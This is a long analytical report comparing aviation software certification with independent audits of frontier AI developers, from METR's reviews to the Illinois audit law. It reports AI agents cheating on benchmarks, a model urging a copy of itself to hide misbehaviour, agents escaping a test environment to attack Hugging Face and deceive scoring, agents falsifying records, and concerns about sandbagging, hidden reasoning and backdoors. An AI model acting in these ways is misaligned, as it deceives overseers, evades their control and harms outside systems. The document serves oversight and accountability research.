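In 1993, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* for software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for 10 billion hours on average before it failed. A tester would expect to wait 1.14 million years for the first failure with one computer, or 114 years with 10,000 computers.

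Fixing bugs as they appear does not shorten the required testing time enough. Butler and Finelli assumed the failure rate of an experimental program would keep falling with each fix, as it had in the data. The programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and finding the last one would have taken more than 300,000 years.

Manufacturers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program failed together far more often than independence would predict. It is also hard to show by testing that very reliable versions fail independently.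 If two versions fail together once in 10 million hours, a tester who runs them for a century has about a 92% chance of seeing no joint failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how long a program that has never failed is likely to keep running. For an observer who starts with no opinion about its failure rate, the chance that a program lasts another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is

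*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 without failing is 50%, and the chance that it will run for another billion is about one in a million. A long run without failure gives reasonable confidence only in another run of about the same length. An observer could be more confident only if they had good reasons to trust the program before the test.

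A successful development process might supply such reasons, but Littlewood and Strigini showed that this evidence is limited too. If all *n* products made with a method have been acceptable, and the observer had no earlier opinion of the method, the expected chance that the next product will be acceptable is (*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2). After ten successes, this is 11/12, or about 92%. Even this estimate holds only if the new product resembles the old ones and somebody could tell that the old ones met the target. Combining a good development record with a long clean test helps, but not dramatically.

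Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, object that these calculations overstate what testing can show, because software does not fail at random like a worn part. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016 and run for 35,040 hours before failing on 29 February 2020. Any change to the software or its surroundings can also make earlier test results irrelevant. Whether or not this objection holds, testing cannot in practice detect a catastrophic failure rate of one in a billion hours.

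### What DO-178C requires instead

*The Use of Formal Methods*, a book chapter on safety-related systems, says that software standards deal mostly with the development process partly because statistical proof is impossible. The main standard in civil aviation is DO-178, which a committee of manufacturers, regulators and other experts first issued in 1982. Version B followed in 1992 and version C in January 2012. Rushby describes version C as essentially a set of supplements to version B.

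The manufacturer first works out what could happen to the aircraft if a piece of software failed. The worst outcome determines the software's level, and the level determines how many of the standard's objectives the developer has to meet. The numbers below are for DO-178B.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Target rate per flight hour | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 66 |
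| B | Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 65 |
| C | Major | 10⁻⁵ | 57 |
| D | Minor | | 28 |
| E | None | | 0 |

An objective states what the developer has to achieve, but usually not how. Many objectives concern *traceability*, which means reviewers can follow each requirement to the code that carries it out and the tests that check it. Suppose an alarm must sound if the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. The developer has to identify the code that carries out this requirement and run tests derived from it.

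*Structural coverage* measures how much of the code those tests exercise. At Level C, the tests must run every statement. At Level B, they must also make every decision in the code come out both ways. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires the tests to show that each condition can change the result by itself. Three tests are enough for the alarm:

| Below 500 feet? | Gear up? | Alarm |
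|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Sounds |
| No | Yes | Silent |
| Yes | No | Silent |

The first two rows show that height matters, and the first and third show that the gear matters. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests of this kind, compared with 1,024 to cover every combination.

Coverage measurements can also expose code that serves no requirement. If a programmer added a line that silenced the alarm on one particular aircraft, tests based on the requirements would probably never run that line. The measurements would show that it had not run, and the developer would have to investigate.

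The standard also requires independence for some objectives, meaning that someone other than an item's developer checks it. Reviewers examine at several stages whether the developer is following the standard.

Some of these requirements look at the product and others at the process:

- **Product:** the tests, and reviews of the requirements and code.
- **Process:** plans, control of versions and changes, and independence.
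- **Both:** traceability, which consists of records but connects parts of the product, and structural coverage, which measures how thoroughly the tests exercised the code.

The severity level comes from an analysis of the whole aircraft.

In aircraft software certification, engineers count requirements and source code as part of the product. For an AI model, the corresponding documents and training code are records of the development process rather than part of the model. So an engineer who asks for more "product evidence" may want material that an outsider with only the finished software could not get.

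### Does a good process show that the product is safe?

Daniels and Tudor quote DO-178C's warning that developing software to one of its levels does not imply a failure rate for that software. Rushby finds this puzzling, because the levels correspond to different target failure rates, yet a higher level only requires more evidence that the software is correct.

McDermid's *Software Safety* (2001) asked whether anyone had evidence that risk varies with these levels, and discussed the advantages of relying on evidence about the product. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) went further, calling rigorous process essential but "not per se evidence of dependability". It also called claims of extraordinary dependability that rest on following a prescribed process "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible".

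The report recommends that developers state exactly what a system should do and under what conditions, and then argue from evidence that it does so. For the alarm, a developer might claim that it sounds within one second whenever the aircraft is below 500 feet with its gear up, provided the altimeter is accurate to 50 feet. The evidence would include an analysis of the code as well as tests, since the report also describes testing alone as insufficient. The developer would also need process records to show that the software on the aircraft is the version the engineers analysed, which is the problem build verification addresses.

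The National Research Council cites a study that found no discernible difference in the number of remaining anomalies, some of them serious safety defects, between aircraft software certified to Level A and Level B. The main difference between the levels is that Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) testing. In a survey, 59% of respondents said MC/DC testing rarely revealed errors, and 12% said it never did. These findings are good evidence against the value of MC/DC, which is expensive, but weak evidence against the whole standard, because software at both levels had to meet almost all the same objectives. Comparing Levels A and D would be a more informative test of the standard.

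Certification has done worse in computer security. Microsoft's Windows 2000 passed an evaluation that cost many millions of dollars. Its successor, Windows Server 2003, had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities even though it had not yet been through such an evaluation. The National Research Council attributes the improvement to fewer coding errors, after Microsoft added steps such as automated code analysis during development. The evaluation did not examine the code as closely as these steps did.

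Defenders of aviation's approach can point to its safety record. Daniels (2014) noted in *The Efficacy of DO-178B* that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had attributed the loss of an aircraft in passenger service to software failure. Some defenders also argue that since nobody can demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours, regulators are right to certify software without such a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) describe this argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and reply that regulators should then acknowledge how limited their confidence is and collect data on which practices work.

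Hardly any of those data are public. Daniels knew of no public figures for the defect rate of Level A software, and Rushby points out that the companies do not publish their internal data. The safety record may owe much to other things, such as thorough accident investigations, slow changes in aircraft design, and pilots who take over when the software goes wrong. In August 2005, a software flaw led a Boeing 777 near Perth to use data from a sensor that had already failed. The aircraft climbed 2,000 feet against the pilot's wishes, but the pilot landed it safely. The National Research Council suspects that much of DO-178B's benefit comes from the safety culture it encourages. If so, the process makes aircraft safer, but a developer who merely produced the paperwork would not get the same result.

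Rushby uses a simple inequality to show how evidence about the process and evidence from tests can work together. Software is "perfect" in this sense if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Then

P(failure) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(failure, if it is imperfect)

Good development practices mainly reduce the first factor, and tests limit the second. Rushby suspects from the record of incidents that the failure rate of recent software is about 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse, a hundred times the target for Level A. If testing keeps the second factor below 10⁻³, certification may reduce the chance that the software is imperfect only to about 10⁻⁴. Rushby calls the argument a sketch, and the inputs are guesses, but it explains how a process can justify more confidence than tests alone, even if the process doesn't always work.

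According to Rushby, essentially all known failures of flight software came from faulty requirements, and none from programming errors. A process that checks code against its requirements may therefore do so very well and still miss the main source of danger.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high. Software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

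The FAA has long let manufacturers' employees do some of its checks. Rushby acknowledged that this can look like a "fox guarding the henhouse", but reported the counterarguments that insiders know their systems better and the FAA needs the extra staff. For the 737 MAX, Boeing selected and managed these employees itself, and the FAA eventually delegated approval of MCAS to them.

Boeing originally designed MCAS for rare high-speed manoeuvres and allowed it to move the stabiliser on the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 the company extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Inspector General of the US Department of Transportation found that some FAA flight-test staff knew about this change, but key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training did not. Boeing had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the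 FAA had agreed. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training officials about the change.

Boeing had also rated an MCAS malfunction as less than catastrophic, because it assumed that pilots would correct it within seconds. FAA rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out a design that relied on one sensor. Investigators for a US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had described the outcome as catastrophic. Boeing had not shared this result with the FAA.

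The software did what its requirements specified, so checking the code against them would not have revealed the danger, but better and more expensive testing could have. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that when Boeing simulated an MCAS malfunction, it left out the sensor failure that could cause it, and therefore the other alarms that would distract the crew. Boeing's own records already contained a warning.

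This case is strong evidence against letting a company control both the reviewers and the information they receive. It is weaker evidence against examining the process, because a reviewer who knew about the 2012 simulator result and the 2016 design change could have challenged the severity rating. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information to the FAA and gives the agency more control over who acts on its behalf.

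### What carries over to trained models

The zero-failure bound applies to trained models too. If a developer tries a million randomly chosen requests and sees no failures, it can be 95% confident that the model fails on fewer than 3 in a million. A model that answers 100 million requests a day could still fail 300 times a day. The bound holds only if the test requests resemble those in real use. It does not cover attacks by someone who knows a backdoor's trigger, or a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. The developer also has to restart the count after updating the model.

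Testing a model is cheaper than flying an aircraft, because a developer can run many copies at once. Testing may be enough when the required failure rate is low but not extremely low. Using a second model to catch the first one's mistakes may also help. But Knight and Leveson's experiment is a reason not to multiply the two failure rates as if the models failed independently, especially if they learned from similar data.

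A developer can require a model to be honest, but nobody can trace that requirement to particular weights as an engineer can trace the requirement for an alarm to its code. Structural coverage doesn't help much either, because every input to a standard dense network uses all the weights, so a backdoor doesn't show up as a part that the tests never reached.

The software used to train a model is ordinary software, however, so developers could apply much of DO-178C to it. A developer could require that no grader receive the model's chain of thought, identify the code that prepares the grader's input, and test that code on every type of training task. An independent reviewer could then check the tests and the resulting logs. This might have caught the errors at Anthropic and OpenAI before they affected training.

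Developers could also set severity levels, so that a model with more dangerous abilities needs more evidence of safety. The 737 MAX shows why someone outside the company should be able to challenge the level it assigns. Aviation's safety record does not carry over to AI, because it comes from decades of experience with similar aircraft, while AI developers often change their models and training methods within months.

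Rushby's inequality is of little use for a model's general behaviour, because nobody expects a language model never to make a mistake. It is more useful for narrower claims, such as the claim that nobody planted a backdoor. If an audit convinces a customer that there is a 1% chance of a backdoor, and tests suggest that any backdoor would affect at most one request in 10,000, the estimated risk for a random request is at most one in a million. An attacker who knows the trigger can use it at will, so for a customer facing such an attacker, the second factor is 1 instead of one in 10,000, and the estimate depends entirely on the audit.

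## METR's reviews inside AI companies

METR had doubted that auditors' success at finding planted flaws was strong evidence that they could find real ones. It has reviewed AI companies by invitation, on terms it negotiated with them, whereas aircraft manufacturers must let regulators review how they develop flight software. In 2025, METR relied heavily on the companies' written answers. By August 2026, its staff were reading AI agents' raw reasoning on OpenAI's premises.

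### Questions that the model could not answer

METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, before its release. Partly by using another AI model to review GPT-5's chain of thought, METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. That conclusion would be much weaker if OpenAI had trained the model to make its reasoning look innocent. METR asked OpenAI to confirm that it had not done this, along with other assumptions on a list called an *assurance checklist*. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading.

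METR sent a similar checklist to Anthropic when it reviewed that company's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. The table paraphrases five of its items.

| What METR asked Anthropic to confirm | What tests of the finished model could show |
|---|---|
| No training had silently reduced an ability relevant to dangerous autonomy or AI research | Further training might bring the ability back, as it did with the sandbagging model Cedar |
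| The model had received no negative reward for reasoning about scheming, deception or reward hacking | Very little, because a tester has no unpenalised version for comparison |
| Nobody had seen the model sandbag at any point in training, including in earlier checkpoints | Nothing about what staff saw, because the final weights would be the same either way |
| Anthropic knew of no tool or setting, withheld from METR, that unlocked extra abilities | A tester might find one by trial and error, at much greater cost |
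| METR's interface showed the model's original reasoning and not a summary | Odd wording might give a summary away, but the tester sees only what the interface returns |

Testing a finished model cannot, even in principle, reveal what the company's employees know or have observed. Other facts are impossible to detect in practice or take more resources to detect. An honest developer can explain most of them in a few sentences.

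METR asked Anthropic to explain each answer briefly and to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. The answers remain confidential.

### How Anthropic's answer changed

METR reviewed Anthropic's report from August to October 2025. Anthropic argued that Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, posed a very low risk of sabotage, by which it meant autonomous misaligned actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. It gave METR the unredacted report, a critique by an internal team, and sample data from its alignment tests. METR could also ask Anthropic staff questions in a shared Slack channel.

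Anthropic first indicated in its checklist answers that training had put negligible pressure on Opus 4's chain of thought. After METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

The correction affected one of Anthropic's main arguments, that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. Anthropic thought a model with a secret motive would have to plan how to conceal it, and was very unlikely to manage this without written reasoning. METR replied that concealment might not require a plan. If training had discouraged the model from writing about bad intentions, it could have learned to leave them out by habit.

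METR also questioned Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4 had not learned to hide its reward hacking. During training, the number of hacks Anthropic caught in the model's code had fallen at the same rate as the number of mentions of hacking it caught in the model's reasoning. If hacks fell from 100 to 50 and mentions from 80 to 40, for example, the model might be cheating half as often and be just as open about it. But it might also have become better at hiding both, since the counts include only what Anthropic caught. METR thought the pressure on the model's reasoning was a reason to take this possibility more seriously.

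METR still agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was very low, mainly because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much damage. An earlier draft of its review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues. The published version lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues, partly because Anthropic had addressed some of those in the draft.

METR's question exposed an error that tests of Opus 4 would probably not have revealed. But METR relied on Anthropic to search its own training records. If Anthropic had looked again and repeated its first answer, METR would have had little basis to dispute it. The reasoning-exposure incidents of 2026 show that a company can believe such an answer and be wrong.

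### One interview and an unverified estimate

METR wanted to compare the checklist answers with what employees believed. It asked to interview people who had not seen the answers and so could not simply repeat them. Anthropic invited volunteers through its internal Slack and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By the time it published its review, METR had managed to interview only one person, and it noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

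One interview can expose a falsehood that everybody at the company knows about, but is unlikely to expose one that few people know about. Suppose that one in ten relevant employees knows that an answer is wrong and would say so. If METR picks interviewees at random, one interview has a 10% chance of finding the problem, while 22 interviews have a

1 − 0.9²² ≈ 90%

chance. Volunteers are not a random sample, and a hundred interviews would not reveal an error that nobody at the company has noticed.

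METR also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of *effective compute*. This is the computing power that older training methods would have needed to reach a model's performance, so it reflects both the computing power used in training and improvements in training methods. A large jump in effective compute between models would suggest a large jump in ability. Anthropic used its estimates to help rule out a dramatic difference between Opus 4 and an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. It told METR how it had made the estimates, and whether Opus 4's final score on a programming benchmark matched projections from early in its reinforcement learning. METR could judge whether the method was sensible but not whether the underlying figures were right.

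METR also asked whether any employee had reported concerns about the risk report. Anthropic replied that it had received no reports of non-compliance with its safety policy relating to sabotage. This reply covers only concerns that someone reported to the company.

Anthropic removed some technical details from the public report, including how it filters training data. It let METR see the removed text and comment publicly on whether the cuts were reasonable, and METR judged that they were. This gave readers some protection against a company hiding embarrassing facts by calling them trade secrets. A nondisclosure agreement required METR to send its review to Anthropic before publication, and Anthropic made no changes to it.

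### Four companies at once

In February 2026 METR began a pilot review of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Instead of assessing one model around the time of its release, METR examined the companies, including models that they had not released, and designed the exercise so that it could repeat it periodically. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the procedure:

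1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought.
2. Each company supplied private information about these models' abilities, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast its AI was improving. METR collected answers through a questionnaire.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its private information METR could disclose.
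5. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication, as a notice and not a request for approval.

METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, meaning a group of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. It asked what the agents could do, whether they might try to start a rogue deployment, and whether the company's safeguards would stop them. Testing a model can help answer the first two questions, but the third depends on each company's monitoring and security, so METR needed information from the companies. It concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments in February and March 2026, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

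The companies had no right to block the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on some earlier arrangements. But METR also wrote that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability", and listed several reasons:

- **Silent exit.** A company could withdraw at any time before it approved the use of its private information, and METR would not announce it. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and then left.
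- **Redactions.** Companies could remove or anonymise any private information about themselves. METR noted this only if it judged the information highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details disappeared without a note.
- **Good relations.** METR depends on companies' willingness to work with it. It set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, avoided obvious comparisons between companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

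METR stands by its conclusions, but a reader who commented on its summary thought that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". The option to leave silently probably made it easier to recruit four competing companies. It also let a company with something to hide withdraw easily, so the report cannot show how common good practice is.

### What OpenAI's answers added for GPT-5.6 Sol

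In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and tried to measure its *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the number of hours a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software, and the measured time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

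| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | About 11 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours, with a 95% range from 13 to 11,400 |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these a reliable measurement. It concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress.

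OpenAI also updated its answers to key parts of the pilot questionnaire and told METR about incidents inside the company. In some of these, a model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. METR found the disclosures reassuring in one respect, because monitoring that can catch this kind of misconduct would probably also catch something worse, such as a model that systematically sought power. METR credited OpenAI with monitoring its internal use of AI extensively and with avoiding training against the chain of thought.

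The same evidence could become ambiguous in later models. If OpenAI reported fewer incidents, the models might have improved or might have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that the usual pre-release tests cannot determine which, because an assessor would need deep access to the company's internal systems. OpenAI could also have legally blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. METR warned readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight.

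In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not realise this until about a week later. METR had praised OpenAI's monitoring of the AI its staff used for their work, and this failure happened during a test. But the delay still weakened METR's reassurance, because METR had treated the incidents OpenAI found as evidence that the company would notice serious misbehaviour.

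### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI then invited METR to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators could see and what they found. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, joined them under contract. They accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models in their analysis.

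The original agreement gave the investigators two days at OpenAI at the end of July. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back for two more visits in August. For the first two visits, OpenAI had selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, which could have made participation in the attack look more common than it was. For the third, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the unauthorised message board the agents used to coordinate. The investigators eventually had about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

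The reviewers could check whether part of this material was complete. They picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. If OpenAI had left out the agents responsible for a tenth of the messages, about ten of the 100 would have had no author in the transcripts. From this test, the reviewers concluded that the dataset included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. The test could not detect communication outside the board, though other searches suggested there was little of it.

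Wijk and colleagues found from the transcripts that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could deceive it. Press accounts had often described the attack as an attempt to steal the benchmark's answers. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 agents on the board took part. A test of a finished model could not have revealed how many agents took part or the reasons they gave.

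The investigators had much less access to other evidence:

- They could not query the research model behind about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said it had withdrawn the model from its own researchers too.
- They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, although they could request more data and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.
- OpenAI limited the period to 26 June to 13 July and agreed to seven questions, one of which it had proposed. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.
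- The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and own investigation had worked.

The AI agents under investigation had also falsified some of the records.

The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators used AI agents to analyse them. Most of these were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, as were about 5% of the agents in the incident. The analysis agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying, and they made errors that went unnoticed for some time. The investigators saw no deliberate deception in the analysis, but were not confident that they would have detected it.

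OpenAI could remove any private information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. It also commented on the report's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. They acknowledged that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future had influenced their judgements about drafting and redactions. They stood by their findings and stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted in the report.

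In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one commenter called the team far too small and the scope far too narrow, and thought it unacceptable to rely on a model that might sympathise with its subjects. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent, because OpenAI controlled the redactions and could refuse access next time, and wanted investigators to have powers like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board. Others pointed out that OpenAI had invited the team back twice, and argued that a limited outside report was much better than OpenAI's account alone.

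US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) raised similar concerns in a letter to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He wrote, citing *The New York Times*, that OpenAI had dictated the terms and provided data on only one week. He added that researchers had since found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. He asked whether METR and Redwood had received data about this activity, and whether OpenAI had refused any of their requests.

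The scope is the more serious problem. The extra visits greatly improved the evidence about one week in July, but more transcripts from that week could not show what in the agents' training had made them behave this way. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR could do neither for the main model at OpenAI.

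### Who may talk to an assessor

Assessors who cannot search a company's systems depend on employees to tell them what to request. In October 2026 it became public that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety team. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own inquiry.

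OpenAI and the three researchers disagree about why they were dismissed. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, which was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said that the company had given her this access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

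OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face. In a joint letter, the three denied any wrongdoing in their contact with METR. They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI has not published the specific violations, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

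OpenAI did not end that work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the four organisations in a pilot programme. But the dispute could make employees more cautious. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, other employees cannot learn from its public statements what they may safely tell an assessor.

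The pilot's rules also restrict assessors' conversations with employees. Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would have "employee-like access". According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. She argued that employees help assessors notice what they have missed.

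OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and there is a procedure for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the pilot and the choice of assessors but judged that the pilot did not fulfil Altman's promise.

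### Documents, testimony and trust

METR based its findings about what happened inside these companies on documents it could read and testimony from individual employees. Where it could check neither, it had to trust the company's statements.

| Finding | Main basis | What METR could check |
|---|---|---|
| Training may have put more than negligible pressure on Opus 4's reasoning | Trust | Anthropic searched its records and reported the result |
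| Anthropic's checklist answers matched what its staff believed | Testimony | One interview |
| Opus 4 was not a dramatic leap in effective compute | Trust | The method, but not the figures |
| OpenAI's monitoring caught GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaving | Trust | The incidents that OpenAI chose to share |
| The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about the scoring | Documents | About 1,300 transcripts and the messages on the board |
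| OpenAI's datasets covered most of the agents' activity | Documents and testimony | Random messages traced to their authors |
| Nothing critical was missing between 26 June and 6 July | Trust | One earlier transcript |

The findings about the July attack have the strongest support, because METR could compare two large sets of records. METR learned about training mostly from company statements. Of these, Anthropic's correction is fairly credible because it weakened the company's own case. METR would have had more reason to check a reassuring answer, for example by reading a random sample of grader inputs.

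## The Illinois audit law and what auditors could verify

METR can review only the companies that invite it, on terms they accept. But an Illinois law requires the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, Senate Bill 315 (the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), in July 2026.

### What the auditor has to check

The requirement applies to a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The count of operations includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

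From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must publish and follow a *frontier AI framework*, which describes how it manages catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which a model helps with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company tests for dangerous abilities, protects its models' weights and manages the AI it uses internally, but the company decides what to promise on each topic.

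The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the section of the Act that contains these duties. That section also requires a report on each new model, with summaries of the company's risk assessments and their results. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

The audit therefore tests whether the company followed its own framework and met the Act's reporting duties, not whether the framework is adequate or the model is safe. Suppose a company promises to test whether each of its models can help someone make biological weapons, and to add safeguards if a model scores above 60%. The auditor would check that the company ran the test and acted on the result, but would not have to repeat the test or consider whether the threshold should have been 30%. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern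 Center for Business and Human Rights, calls the audit "relatively modest" for this reason.

The auditor can demand all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including the full text of documents that the company redacted before publishing. The Act does not mention staff interviews or access to the model. An auditor's right to see training logs may depend on what the company has promised. If the company states in its framework that graders never see a model's chain of thought, the graders' inputs are clearly relevant. Without such a claim, the company could argue that the auditor does not need them.

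| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Independence | Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other |
| Payment | The company may pay the auditor, but not according to the results |
| Competence | The auditor must have shown that it can do the work, and have experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety |
| Audit report | It covers compliance, material deviations, internal controls, methods, the information reviewed and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs it |
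| Publication | The company posts a summary and a redacted report within 30 days of receiving the report, and sends the redacted version to the state |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, in a lawsuit that only the Attorney General can bring |

The company may redact trade secrets and information that could harm security or public safety. It must say what type of material it removed and why, but the Act gives state officials no explicit right to the full report.

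The company must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The Act contains no comparable duty to keep grader inputs, training data or test logs. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) makes a similar objection to a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, arguing that oversight begins too late without independent verification and records made as events happen.

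The whistleblower rules also do not cover reports to the auditor. They protect employees who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a grave danger or a violation to state or federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company. The Act therefore does not remove the uncertainty that OpenAI's dismissals may have created for employees who talk to assessors.

### California, New York and the European Union

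Illinois took many of its rules from two earlier state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists duties common to such laws, including risk assessments, published model reports and incident reporting. Neither California nor New York requires an annual independent audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's legislature had passed an audit requirement but dropped it after months of negotiations, which the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights said industry heavily influenced.

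The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Publication lets outsiders compare a company's promises with its visible behaviour. But until Anthropic itself knew that its graders could see its models' reasoning, publication would not have revealed it.

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick et al., 2025) explains that companies which sign must make someone, who can be on their own staff, responsible for assessing how they manage systemic risk and reporting the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code also calls for outside evaluations of the riskiest models, with some exceptions,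 and for documentation that regulators can request. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model, with access to its source code if necessary. The EU gives its regulator more direct access than Illinois does, but Illinois requires a regular outside check on whether the company keeps its promises.

### Four levels of assurance

The Illinois Act does not specify how sure an auditor has to be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make this clear. Their cost estimates are very rough.

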